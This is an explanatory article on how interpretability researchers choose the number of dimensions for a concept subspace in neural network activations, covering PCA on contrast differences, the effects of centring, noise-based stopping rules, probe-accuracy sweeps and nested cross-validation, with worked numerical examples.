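# How to choose the number of dimensions for a concept in a neural network's activations

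## What a concept's number of dimensions can mean

A concept subspace is a set of directions in a neural network's activations that researchers take to carry one human-understandable concept, such as truthfulness, gender or the day of the week. Its rank is the number of independent directions in the set. Anyone who wants to read, change or delete a concept in a network has to choose a rank, usually without a theory to determine it. In *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts with many values, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) describe the rank as "generally not known in advance" and expect it to vary a good deal between concepts.

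A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation, which can be treated as a vector h in d-dimensional space. The language models in *MANCE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from activations, have d between 896 and 5,376.

To find the part of this space that carries a concept, researchers often start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that match as closely as possible except that only one has the concept. For the plural, a pair could be "The kids walk the dog" and "The kid walks the dog". Subtracting the singular sentence's activation from the plural sentence's activation gives a contrast difference. The subtraction cancels what the two sentences share and leaves the concept, along with anything else that differs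 between them. Averaging over many pairs removes some of these other differences and gives a single vector, the difference in means.

A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. The usual way to describe it is with an orthonormal basis, which is a set of k vectors of length one at right angles to each other. These vectors form the columns of a matrix U with d rows. For an activation h, the product Uᵀh gives k coordinates, one per basis vector. Multiplying these coordinates by U gives UUᵀh, the projection of h onto the subspace, which is the part of h inside it. The remainder, h − UUᵀh, is the part outside. For example, if d = 2, the only basis vector is u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then the coordinate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the projection is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Deleting the concept means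 keeping only the remainder, while swapping it between two inputs means exchanging their projections and keeping each input's remainder.

### Finding directions and deciding where to stop

Any rank depends on two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is the estimator, which takes data and returns directions, usually in some order. The second is the selection criterion, which determines how many of those directions to keep.

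Principal component analysis (PCA) is an estimator that orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. Choosing how many of those directions to keep requires a criterion, such as keeping the fewest that hold 98% of the total variance. The share of the variance that a subspace holds is its explained variance. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) applies the 98% rule to a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and finds 60 to 70 dimensions. The number stayed in that range when the amount of data and the number of examples in the prompt changed, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on either. This stability doesn't justify the choice of 98%, because a lower threshold on the same directions would have given a smaller number.

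The same criterion can also give very different ranks with different estimators. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) used a language model's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech, and measured the saturation rank, the smallest number of dimensions at which the prediction comes close to its best. Reduced-rank regression, which picks directions for their use in the prediction, saturated at tens of dimensions, with a mean of 20 for one set of podcast recordings, while PCA generally needed hundreds.

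The same k can mean different things under different estimators. Appapogu and colleagues tried k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with several of them. Under PCA, k is the number of leading principal directions used. With a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of directions, k is the number of dictionary entries used, chosen because they best match the concept.

A concept's subspace is also not always unique. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) extracted subspaces for gender and profession from BERT, a text model, using either the weights of a linear classifier or LEACE, a method for deleting concepts. New classifiers did about as well on either subspace as on the whole activation. However, the subspace from the classifier weights left a good deal of information about the concept outside it,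 while the one from LEACE left almost none. So BERT represents gender and profession redundantly, and a count of dimensions primarily describes one subspace found by one method.

### Four quantities under one name

Researchers use "the dimension of a concept" for at least four quantities.

A concept's number of dimensions can mean the number of directions along which the differences between contrast pairs vary. If every pair's difference were a multiple of the same vector, the number would be 1. In practice, the direction varies somewhat from pair to pair, so the number depends on which pairs are included. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the language subspace is the span of the differences between points for the same content in two languages. Its effective dimensionality, a count that gives little weight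 to weak directions, grew with the number of languages and reached up to half of all available dimensions.

A concept's number of dimensions can also mean the number that a linear probe needs. A probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained to read the concept from activations. Researchers test it on held-out data, which they did not use to find the subspace or train the probe, and look for the smallest number of dimensions, k, at which the score levels off. This number can be very low. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), a single direction in the later layers separated literal from figurative uses of a noun with an AUROC of around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Naowarat and colleagues also cite Hernandez and Andreas (2021), who found linguistic concepts that a probe can decode from fewer dimensions than the concept has classes.

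A network may hold information it never uses, so the number of dimensions that hold information about a concept can differ from the number that the model's behaviour depends on. To measure the second number, researchers change the part of the activation inside a subspace and observe the output. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that one dimension was enough to control whether two language models produced singular or plural forms. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in French. French gender may need more dimensions, or the method may have found the wrong one.

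Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, whether the cloud is flat or curved. For example, a mountain road bends through three dimensions, but a single number, the distance from its start, specifies any position on it.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, clustered at the corners of a heptagon. In an idealised version, the average activation for Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round. Different ways of counting the concept's dimensions give different numbers for this arrangement.

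| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

All other coordinates are zero. The seven points average to the origin, and the squares in each column add up to 3.5, so one direction explains 50% of the variance and two explain 100%. The 21 differences between pairs of days lie in the same plane, so the linear dimension is 2.

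A linear reader that uses only the first coordinate cannot separate Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. A tilted direction would give all seven days different values, but even the best tilt leaves some pair of days only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle, so modest noise would mix them up. With both coordinates, a straight line can separate each day from the other six. However, one number, the angle, is enough to specify a day's position on the circle, so the circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

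The averages for the seven days need not lie in a plane. If they were all equally far from one another, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron, they would span 6 dimensions, with a sixth of the spread in each. A concept with seven values can therefore have a linear dimension anywhere from 1, if all the averages fall on a line, to 6.

The shape in real models is more complicated than the table shows. Engels and colleagues usually found the circle in the second and third principal components, because the first is an "intensity" direction that sets the circle's radius. They suggest treating the whole shape as a cone, whose surface spans three linear dimensions and has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Giving the circle an intrinsic dimension of 1 also assumes that the arcs between the days mean something. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence for seven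 discrete states instead, which would make the circle a curve that researchers drew through seven points.

### Why K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions

The limit of 6 dimensions for seven days is an instance of a general bound. Suppose a concept has K classes, where class j has average activation μ_j and makes up a share p_j > 0 of the data. The overall average is μ = p₁μ₁ + … + p_Kμ_K. Centring the class averages means subtracting μ from each. The centred averages, weighted by their shares, sum to μ − μ = 0. Each one is therefore a combination of the others, so together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Without centring, they can span K.

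For a binary concept, K − 1 is 1, and both centred averages are multiples of μ₁ − μ₂ however the network represents the concept. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones therefore always gives one direction, so the result is not evidence that truthfulness is one-dimensional.

The K − 1 bound also applies to deleting a concept linearly. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. To make the averages equal, a linear map must send every column of the cross-covariance matrix between activations and class labels to zero. The column for class j is p_j(μ_j − μ), the class's frequency times the difference between its average and the overall average. These columns span at most K − 1 dimensions, so deleting that many is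 enough. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, apply the result to unwanted language or source information in document embeddings. With three languages, they need to delete at most 2 dimensions. The guarantee holds for the data used in the fit, but Naowarat and colleagues still measured substantial leakage on unseen speech data after applying LEACE.

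K − 1 is an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower. *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings* (2021) traces this limit for linear discriminant analysis to Fisher in 1936. It also found that ten related languages, from the Austronesian or the Italic family, needed a smaller subspace than ten random ones. Some researchers still choose the number from the label count. Guerner and colleagues use one dimension fewer than the concept has values, and Naowarat and colleagues mostly use as many dimensions as there are classes. These rules are simple and reproducible, but they depend on the list of labels and ignore the activations.

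The bound also applies only to class averages. Suppose one class sits at −1 and +1 along some direction and the other at −3 and +3. Both average to zero, so a linear classifier that compares averages cannot separate them, but a classifier that squares the coordinate can do so perfectly. *MANCE* handles this by deleting the difference in means and then the two directions along which the spread of the two classes differs most, which removes at most three dimensions for a binary concept. The differences within individual contrast pairs also vary around their mean, and n of them can span up to n dimensions (or d, if that is smaller). If a yes-or-no concept is reported to have rank 5, that rank must therefore come from something other than the two class averages.

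### What rides on the number

If a subspace has too few dimensions, it leaves out part of the concept, so reading the concept from the subspace misses that part and deleting the subspace doesn't remove it. If it has too many, it also includes other concepts and noise. Naowarat and colleagues saw both effects when they looked for a subspace that carries speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. With 40 dimensions, the subspace missed much of the information about speakers who weren't in the estimation data, even when the estimate used 1,172 speakers. Increasing the number of dimensions to 700 steadily captured more of this information, but also more and more information about phones, the individual speech sounds.

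For the literal and figurative nouns, adding dimensions beyond the first lowered AUROC from the middle layers onward. When the aim is to delete a concept, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, treat the rank as a trade-off between removing more of the concept and preserving more of everything else.

The rank does not always matter this much. Appapogu and colleagues steered models by pushing their activations towards points from each candidate subspace while the models wrote, then scored the text from 0 to 2. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, a single difference-in-means direction scored 1.04 and a subspace built from differences between class averages scored 1.59. The subspaces had an offset, so sampling started from the concept's average activation, while the single direction had none. The researchers attributed much of the advantage to this offset, and the scores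 of the offset subspaces changed little between rank 1 and rank 16.

Researchers choose the number of dimensions using four kinds of evidence: the spread of contrast differences, probe accuracy on held-out data, the effect of interventions on the model's behaviour, and estimates of intrinsic dimension.

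## Scree plots and explained variance of contrast differences

The variance of contrast differences is the easiest evidence to collect, because it requires only the activations for a set of contrast pairs. A researcher runs PCA on the differences, checks how much variance each component explains, and decides how many components to keep. That number depends heavily on whether the researcher first subtracts the mean difference and on how much variance noise alone would produce.

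### From a matrix of differences to a plot

The differences from n contrast pairs form the rows of an n × d matrix D, where d is the dimension of the model's activations. For example, 200 pairs from Llama-3-8B, a language model with d = 4,096, give a 200 × 4,096 matrix. For any unit vector u, the entries of Du are the components of the differences along u. The mean of the squared components measures the spread along u and equals uᵀSu, where S = DᵀD/n.

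PCA returns the eigenvectors of S, which are perpendicular directions u that S stretches without turning, so Su = λu. The eigenvalue λ equals the spread along u. The eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the differences, so the first k directions explain a share (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) of the total.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives these numbers without building the d-by-d matrix S. It factors D into directions and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and λ_j = σ_j²/n.

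A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in order from largest to smallest. In the ideal plot, a few large eigenvalues are followed by a sharp drop to a long tail of small ones, so it is obvious how many dimensions to keep.

### Centring can remove the concept

Standard PCA begins by centring the rows of the matrix. *Autonomous phase discovery* (2026), for example, centres a trained encoder's representations before taking the SVD. Centring a cloud of activations does no harm, because the mean is only the cloud's location. But centring contrast differences subtracts their mean m, which is the difference in means and often the concept itself.

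If C is the matrix that replaces S after centring, then S = C + mmᵀ, where the term mmᵀ has strength |m|² along the mean difference m.

Centring can hide a concept, as it does for these four differences in two dimensions: (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 2) and (5, −2). Every pair moves in the positive direction along the first axis, by 4 on average, so this axis carries the concept. The second coordinate is unrelated to the concept and averages to zero. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 17 along the first axis and 2.5 along the second, so the concept accounts for 87% of the total. With centring, they are 1 and 2.5, so the leading component is now the second axis, which accounts for 71%. The first axis keeps an eigenvalue of 1 only because the size of the shift varies between pairs. If every pair moved by exactly 4 along that axis, its eigenvalue after centring would be 0.

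Uncentred eigenvalues describe all the directions that the differences occupy, including the mean difference, while centred eigenvalues describe only how individual pairs vary around that mean. A concept that adds the same vector to every input has an uncentred rank of 1 and a centred rank of 0. A concept subspace built from k centred directions therefore usually needs the mean difference as well, which can raise its rank to k + 1.

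If software always centres the data, a researcher can still keep the concept by reversing the sign of half the differences. This leaves S unchanged, because (−δ)(−δ)ᵀ = δδᵀ. The concept then points one way in half the rows and the opposite way in the rest, so the mean shrinks towards zero and centring removes little. In the example, reversing the first two differences gives a mean of (1, 0) and centred eigenvalues of 16 and 2.5, close to the uncentred 17 and 2.5. Subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its members has the same effect, since it leaves +δ/2 and −δ/2.

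*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) took the differences between slow and fast reasoning in 4,000 pairs, reversed half of them, and computed the first principal component. It then fixed the component's sign so that it pointed from slow to fast, and tested on about 2,000 further pairs whether the component could tell reversed differences from unreversed ones.

The best-known use of PCA on differences is in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to read and control concepts in language models. For functions such as honesty, the paper pairs a prompt that asks for the behaviour with a reference prompt, and multiplies every second difference by −1. For concepts such as truthfulness, it pairs stimuli at random and without labels, so the concept difference is positive in some pairs and negative in others. Either way, the mean difference should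 be near zero. The appendix describes normalising each difference and fitting PCA but doesn't mention centring, which would change little for these inputs.

The step matters to anyone who reuses the method on differences that all run from "without the concept" to "with the concept". An adaptation of the code, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), subtracts the mean of the training data before fitting PCA. For these differences, that subtraction removes most of the concept.

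Random pairs also have a drawback compared with matched pairs. The difference between two independent draws has twice the covariance of a single draw, so apart from the normalisation, PCA on random differences finds the same directions as PCA on the activations themselves. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and their average activations are a distance g apart. Half the random pairs mix true with false, and in the other half the concept cancels, so the concept adds g²/2 to the spread along its direction, compared with g² for matched pairs. Random pairs also keep the variation in topic, length and everything else that matched pairs cancel. Zou and colleagues found that PCA on differences can work better when the two stimuli in a pair are similar except for the concept.

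*Representation Engineering* (2023) keeps only the first principal component, which it calls the reading vector, so its rank is 1 regardless of the eigenvalues. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses the same pipeline to distinguish correct from incorrect code, keeping one component per layer and choosing the layer with held-out data.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) estimates a concept's direction without eigenvalues. It normalises the differences and treats them as samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution's centre is the sum of the normalised differences, rescaled to length one. This always gives a single direction, so it cannot suggest a rank. However, the average of the normalised differences has a length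 R between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the spread a centred scree plot leaves out. The normalised differences have a total spread of 1 around the origin, and centring removes exactly R² of it. If R is 0.6, the shared shift makes up 36% of the spread, and a centred scree plot describes only the other 64%.

### Where to stop

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 10. Common stopping rules give the following results.

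| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Keep what comes before the plot flattens; the large drop is from 6 to 2 | 1 |
| Above average | Keep eigenvalues larger than the mean, 10/4 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)²/Σλ² = 100/42 | 2.4 |
| 80% threshold | 60%, 80% | 2 |
| 90% threshold | 60%, 80%, 90% | 3 |
| 95% threshold | 60%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 4 |

The elbow depends on who is looking and how they draw the plot. On a linear axis, the drop from 6 to 2 is four times the drop from 2 to 1. On a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, the first drop is a factor of 3 and the second a factor of 2, so the bend is much less clear.

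The above-average rule is better known as the Kaiser–Guttman criterion, which keeps eigenvalues above 1. This cutoff assumes that every coordinate has been scaled to a variance of 1, which makes the average eigenvalue 1. In the unscaled example, it would keep two directions instead of one.

The participation ratio needs no cutoff. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k, and it falls as the variance becomes less evenly spread. It is rarely a whole number, so it is better for comparing concepts or layers than for choosing a subspace. It can also rise when a dimension is removed. For example, if the eigenvalue of 6 came entirely from the mean difference, centring would leave 2, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio would rise from 2.4 to 2.7.

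A threshold on explained variance is the simplest rule to state and reproduce, but no theory favours 90% over 80% or 95%. The choice matters most when the spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues, because a slightly higher threshold can then add many directions. Activations usually have such a tail, and much of it can come from the particular sample rather than the concept.

### What noise alone produces

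Suppose that 200 differences in 4,096 dimensions are pure noise, with every coordinate independent and of variance 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction. However, 200 differences span at most 200 dimensions, so the total variance of about 4,096 is divided among at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues. Their average is therefore about 4,096/200, or 20.5.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, gives the approximate range of the non-zero eigenvalues around their average. With γ = d/n and noise variance s², they lie between s²(√γ − 1)² and s²(√γ + 1)². Here γ is 20.48, so the range is about 12.4s² to 30.5s².

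On the scree plot for this dataset, the eigenvalues fall smoothly from about 30 to 12, then drop to zero after the 200th. A 90% threshold keeps about 170 directions. The participation ratio is about 191, from the approximation nd/(n + d). The above-average rule, applied to the non-zero eigenvalues, keeps just under half of the 200. These counts mostly reflect the number of differences. With 400 noise differences, the participation ratio would rise to about 364. A rank that grows with the number of pairs is therefore a warning sign that it reflects sample size rather than the concept.

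Suppose one real direction adds θ units of variance to the noise. It produces an eigenvalue above the noise range only if θ is larger than s²√γ, which is about 4.5 here. If θ is smaller, the leading component is almost unrelated to the direction. If θ is larger, the direction produces an eigenvalue of about (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) when s² = 1. For example, if θ is 10, the true variance along the direction is 11, but the sample eigenvalue is about 33.5, only a little above the noise limit of 30.5. The leading component's cosine with the true direction is then about 0.51, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Since the detection limit is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many pairs.

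For uncentred differences, the same limit applies to a shared shift, with θ equal to the squared length of the true mean difference. A plain average finds this shift better than PCA because it uses the fact that the shift has the same sign in every pair. If the squared length is 10, the average of the 200 differences has a cosine of about 0.57 with the true direction, compared with 0.51 for the leading component.

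Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 stimuli or pairs. They report that, because the examples are so few compared with the dimensions, a small fraction of their runs performed much worse than average. They attribute this to random samples that happened to include superficial features, which the first component then captured. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they drew stimuli at random from a set of 50 science questions. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 to 4.6 percentage points across 15 trials, depending on model size.

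A few pairs can be enough to reveal a shared direction when it is strong. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran PCA on ten differences between word vectors for gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". According to the post *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast*, the first component explained most of the variance. If the ten differences were independent noise in 300 dimensions, a common size for word vectors, the first component would explain only about 14%.

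### Rules that correct for noise

The Marchenko–Pastur range applies to noise that is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. In real activations, some coordinates vary far more than others, so researchers usually estimate the noise level from the data.

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. The researcher generates many random datasets with the same n and d as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and compares them with the real eigenvalues by rank. Starting from the largest, the researcher keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds a cutoff, commonly the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at that rank, and stops at the first one that doesn't. On the 200 noise differences, this method keeps no components about 95% of the time, while the 90% explained-variance threshold keeps 170.

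A common way to make the random datasets is to shuffle each column of D separately, which preserves the variance of each coordinate and removes the correlations between coordinates. For uncentred differences, the random datasets can be made by flipping the sign of each entry at random, which keeps the size of every entry but removes both the mean difference and the correlations. Shuffling fails here because it leaves each column's mean unchanged, so the random datasets would still contain the full mean difference. Flipping the signs of whole rows also fails, because it leaves S unchanged.

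Parallel analysis can miss weak directions when another is very strong. In the noise example, suppose a shared shift adds as much spread as all the noise together, evenly across the 4,096 coordinates. The random datasets keep this extra spread, so their largest eigenvalue doubles from about 30.5 to 61. A second real direction would then have to add about 39 units of variance to pass, instead of 4.5. Deleting the first direction from the differences and repeating the test on what remains fixes this.

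Matan Gavish and David Donoho (2014) derived a singular value cutoff for a different goal, which is to reconstruct the underlying signal with the smallest squared error from the components that are kept. For a square n-by-n matrix with noise of standard deviation s, the cutoff is (4/√3)s√n, or about 2.31s√n. If s is unknown, a related formula uses the median singular value of the data.

For a 200 by 4,096 matrix with unit noise, their formula keeps singular values above about 96, or eigenvalues above about 46, so a direction must add about 24 units of variance to be kept. The rule therefore drops the direction with θ = 10, even though it is detectable. Its estimate is so inaccurate that including it adds more error to the reconstruction than it removes. Parallel analysis is better for finding out whether a second direction exists, but someone who wants to use the estimated directions has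 a reason to prefer the stricter cutoff.

Cross-validation works without a model of the noise. A researcher finds the directions on one half of the pairs and measures the spread of the other half along them. In the noise example, the held-out spread is about 1 along a leading direction with a training eigenvalue of 30, as it is along any other direction. The 170 directions that accounted for 90% of the training spread would account for about 4% of the held-out spread (170/4,096).

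Held-out spread alone doesn't determine how many directions to keep, because adding a direction never lowers the total. One solution is to keep a direction only if its held-out spread exceeds that of random directions. Neuroscientists use another method for recordings in which an animal sees each image twice. They find components from the first viewing, project the responses from both viewings onto each one, and average the product of the two projections over images. Noise that is independent between viewings contributes zero on average. For contrast differences, two wordings of each pair could serve as the two viewings.

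None of these methods removes a nuisance that appears consistently across pairs. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the first principal component of differences between words in layer 0 of the language model Gemma-2-2b mainly encodes the difference in length between the words' last tokens. This component would pass a noise test, and more pairs would make it stand out more. Better-matched pairs protect against this, as do two wordings that differ in the nuisance.

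### Two spectra from language models

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* applies its 98% rule to a cross-covariance matrix. The researchers took activations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B for prompts with 12 worked examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital. For each prompt, they also took the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the correct answer. They computed the cross-covariance between the activations and these answer vectors, applied SVD, and set the 98% threshold on the sum of squared singular values. Unlike PCA on contrast differences, this method gives a low score to a direction along which activations vary widely if that variation is unrelated to the answer.

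The percentages are not comparable with ordinary explained variance either. The singular values of a cross-covariance matrix are already covariances, so squaring them gives extra weight to the largest. If they were 6, 2, 1 and 1, a 90% threshold would keep three directions, but with their squares, 36, 4, 1 and 1, it would keep only two.

When the researchers increased the number of examples in the estimate, the rank fell from 69 to 61 and then stayed at 61 or 62 for sets of 150 to 210 examples. They attribute the fall to overestimation in small samples, where a strict threshold retains noisy directions from the tail. In pure noise, the rank would have risen with the sample size, so the fall suggests that real structure dominates the spectrum. With 2 to 12 worked examples in the prompt, the rank varied from 68 to 74, averaged 71, and showed no trend.

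The researchers warn that the data do not determine a single "true" rank, and that the absolute number depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold. The average activations for 34 relations span at most 34 dimensions, so at least 27 of the 61 directions must lie outside that span. Some of these may reflect particular answers within a relation, since the vectors for answers such as Paris and Rome differ.

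Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, applied SVD to probes instead of activations. They divided harmfulness into 55 subconcepts, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each subconcept, they trained a linear probe on each layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate 10 harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. They stacked each layer's 55 weight vectors into a matrix and counted the singular directions needed to reach a share τ of the sum of squared singular values. At τ = 95%, one direction was enough in every layer except the second-to-last. They concluded that the harmfulness subspace is low-rank.

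The formulas do not centre the weight vectors, so the first direction can be the part that all 55 probes share. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, 95% of the uncentred variance in one direction means that a typical probe has a cosine of about 0.97 with it, so the 95% measures how similar the probes are. Part of this similarity may come from the design, because all 55 probes separate harmful prompts from the same kind of ordinary instruction, and whatever sets those instructions apart will appear in every probe. Centring the weight vectors would remove the shared part and show how the kinds of harm differ from one another.

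Shah and colleagues also found evidence of further directions. They deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were again highly accurate, so deleting one direction per subconcept had not removed all the information. The spectrum of the new weight vectors was less concentrated than that of the original ones. No layer reached rank 1 at τ = 95%, and τ had to be lowered to 84% before all layers did. The researchers interpret this as a second, approximately one-dimensional subspace at right angles to the first. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but at lower values of τ.

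### Explained variance as a guide to true sources

All these rules assume that a direction with more variance is more likely to be real. In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on simulated data, generating 100 observed variables from 2, 5 or 10 known hidden ones. They varied the sample size, the noise, the correlations between hidden variables and how the hidden variables combined, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

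The analysis included only components with eigenvalues above 1. A component counted as valid if it correlated significantly with one hidden variable, more strongly than it did with any other hidden variable and more strongly than any other component did. Its construct validity is the share of simulations in which it was valid. Average construct validity was 57.9% with 2 hidden variables, 34.9% with 5 and 19.8% with 10.

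Explained variance was a poor guide to validity. Its correlation with validity was 0.24 for systems with 2 hidden variables, −0.03 for 5 and −0.13 for 10. No threshold on explained variance separated valid from invalid components. Even when a validity of 60% counted as good enough, a component above any given threshold had at most a 35% chance of being that valid. This chance peaked at a threshold of about 20% of the variance, then fell because higher thresholds increasingly select only the first component. In 41.3% of the simulation settings, the first component was less valid than the second.

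In the 69 most extreme settings, the first component had a validity below 10% while the second was above 90%. In all of them, every hidden variable pushed every observed variable in the same direction. The first component then tends to blend all the hidden variables. Similarly, the first uncentred component of a set of contrast differences picks up everything the pairs have in common, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

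Repeating the analysis on a second dataset from the same system did not help identify valid components. Components that replicated every time were less likely to be valid than those that replicated slightly less reliably. PCA depends only on the covariances in the data, so stable covariances produce stable components whether or not they match a hidden variable. A rank that stays the same across samples is therefore good evidence against sampling noise, but weak evidence that the directions are meaningful.

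When hidden variables were uncorrelated, combined linearly, differed in importance and had both positive and negative effects, the best PCA settings reached a validity of 100% with 2 or 5 hidden variables and 97.2% with 10. Equal importance is a problem because two equally strong sources produce a round cloud of points, in which no pair of axes is better than any other.

This last case also limits what the study implies for choosing a rank. In a round cloud, PCA can find the correct plane and still fail the test, because its axes are an arbitrary rotation of the true ones. That failure matters for interpreting or steering along individual components, but deleting or swapping a whole subspace requires only the correct plane. The study also concerns sources of variance in data, and researchers know of networks in which a direction's variance doesn't match how much the network uses it.

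The number of components can also be wrong. Hope and colleagues examined 29 language scores from 1,367 people who had had a stroke, for which the eigenvalue-above-1 rule gives three components. They then searched for the simulation whose covariances best matched the real ones. The best match had 10 hidden variables in one search and 48 in a wider one. They caution that many different systems could fit the data about equally well, so these are not estimates of the true number, but they show that a scree plot with three large eigenvalues could come from far more than three sources.

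## Probe accuracy as dimensions are added

Probe accuracy takes the concept's labels into account, whereas explained variance measures how activations spread out, whether or not the spread is related to the concept. In a probe sweep, a researcher increases the number of dimensions, k, and measures the probe's accuracy on held-out data until it stops improving. The k at which it stops, called the saturation rank, depends on the kind of probe, the number of labels, and how the researcher splits the data, orders the directions and reads the curve.

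### Splitting the data three ways

A sweep involves finding the subspace and training the probe, and both steps can overfit the sample. Naowarat and colleagues therefore divide their data into three non-overlapping sets. They find the subspace on the first set, train the probe on the second and report its accuracy on the third. Earlier work on deleting concepts often used the same data for both finding the subspace and training the probe.

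The most damaging mistake is to include the test examples when finding the subspace. Suppose a researcher has 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, all pure noise with variance 1 in each, and randomly assigns half to each of two classes. If the researcher computes the difference in means from all 200, it points slightly towards every example of one class and slightly away from every example of the other, because each example contributes to its own class's average. These small effects add up over 4,096 dimensions, so each class's average lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the midpoint along this direction. A probe on this direction would classify nearly all 200 examples correctly, even if the researcher trained it on one half and tested it on the other, but it would be right only half the time on new examples.

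This effect shrinks slowly with more data. With 5,000 examples per class, the same mistake would still give about 74% accuracy on random labels. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for subspaces that represent digits, carries and other quantities while language models do arithmetic. They estimated each subspace on all the problems they analysed, and acknowledge that their later cross-validation doesn't test the whole procedure on unseen problems.

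Related examples should also go in the same fold, which is the usual practice. Otherwise, the probe could be trained on "The kids walk the dog" and tested on "The kid walks the dog", which is mostly the same sentence. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts all the answers to one question in the same fold.

### Reading the curve

Suppose five-fold cross-validation gives these average accuracies:

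| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.850 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The simplest rule is to choose the number of dimensions with the highest probe accuracy, which is k = 8. But if the curve is nearly flat, small random differences determine where the peak falls.

A tolerance rule takes the smallest k whose score is within a fixed distance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.05, any accuracy of at least 0.84 is enough, so the rule gives k = 2. The researcher chooses the tolerance, just as they choose the threshold for explained variance.

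The one-standard-error rule replaces the fixed tolerance with the standard error of the best score, which is the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. If the standard error is 0.010 at k = 8, the rule selects the smallest k with an accuracy of at least 0.880, which is 5. The standard error is only approximate because the training sets of different folds overlap, so the fold scores aren't independent.

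### Why the same data cannot choose k and report the score

Choosing k on the test set inflates the reported accuracy because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by chance. If ten values of k all have a true accuracy of 80%, each accuracy measured on 200 test examples has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The highest would average about 84% if the ten measurements were independent. Because they share the same test examples, their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the inflation from more than 4 points to about 1.4. Choosing the layer on the same test set increases the inflation by adding more candidates.

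Nested cross-validation keeps the two jobs apart with an outer and an inner loop. With five outer and three inner folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into three inner folds. For each k, find the subspace and train the probe on two of them, then score the probe on the third. Do this three times, so that each inner fold serves once as the test, and average the scores.
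3. Choose k from these averages with one of the rules above.
4. Find the subspace and train the probe again with this k on all the data outside the outer fold, then score the probe once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

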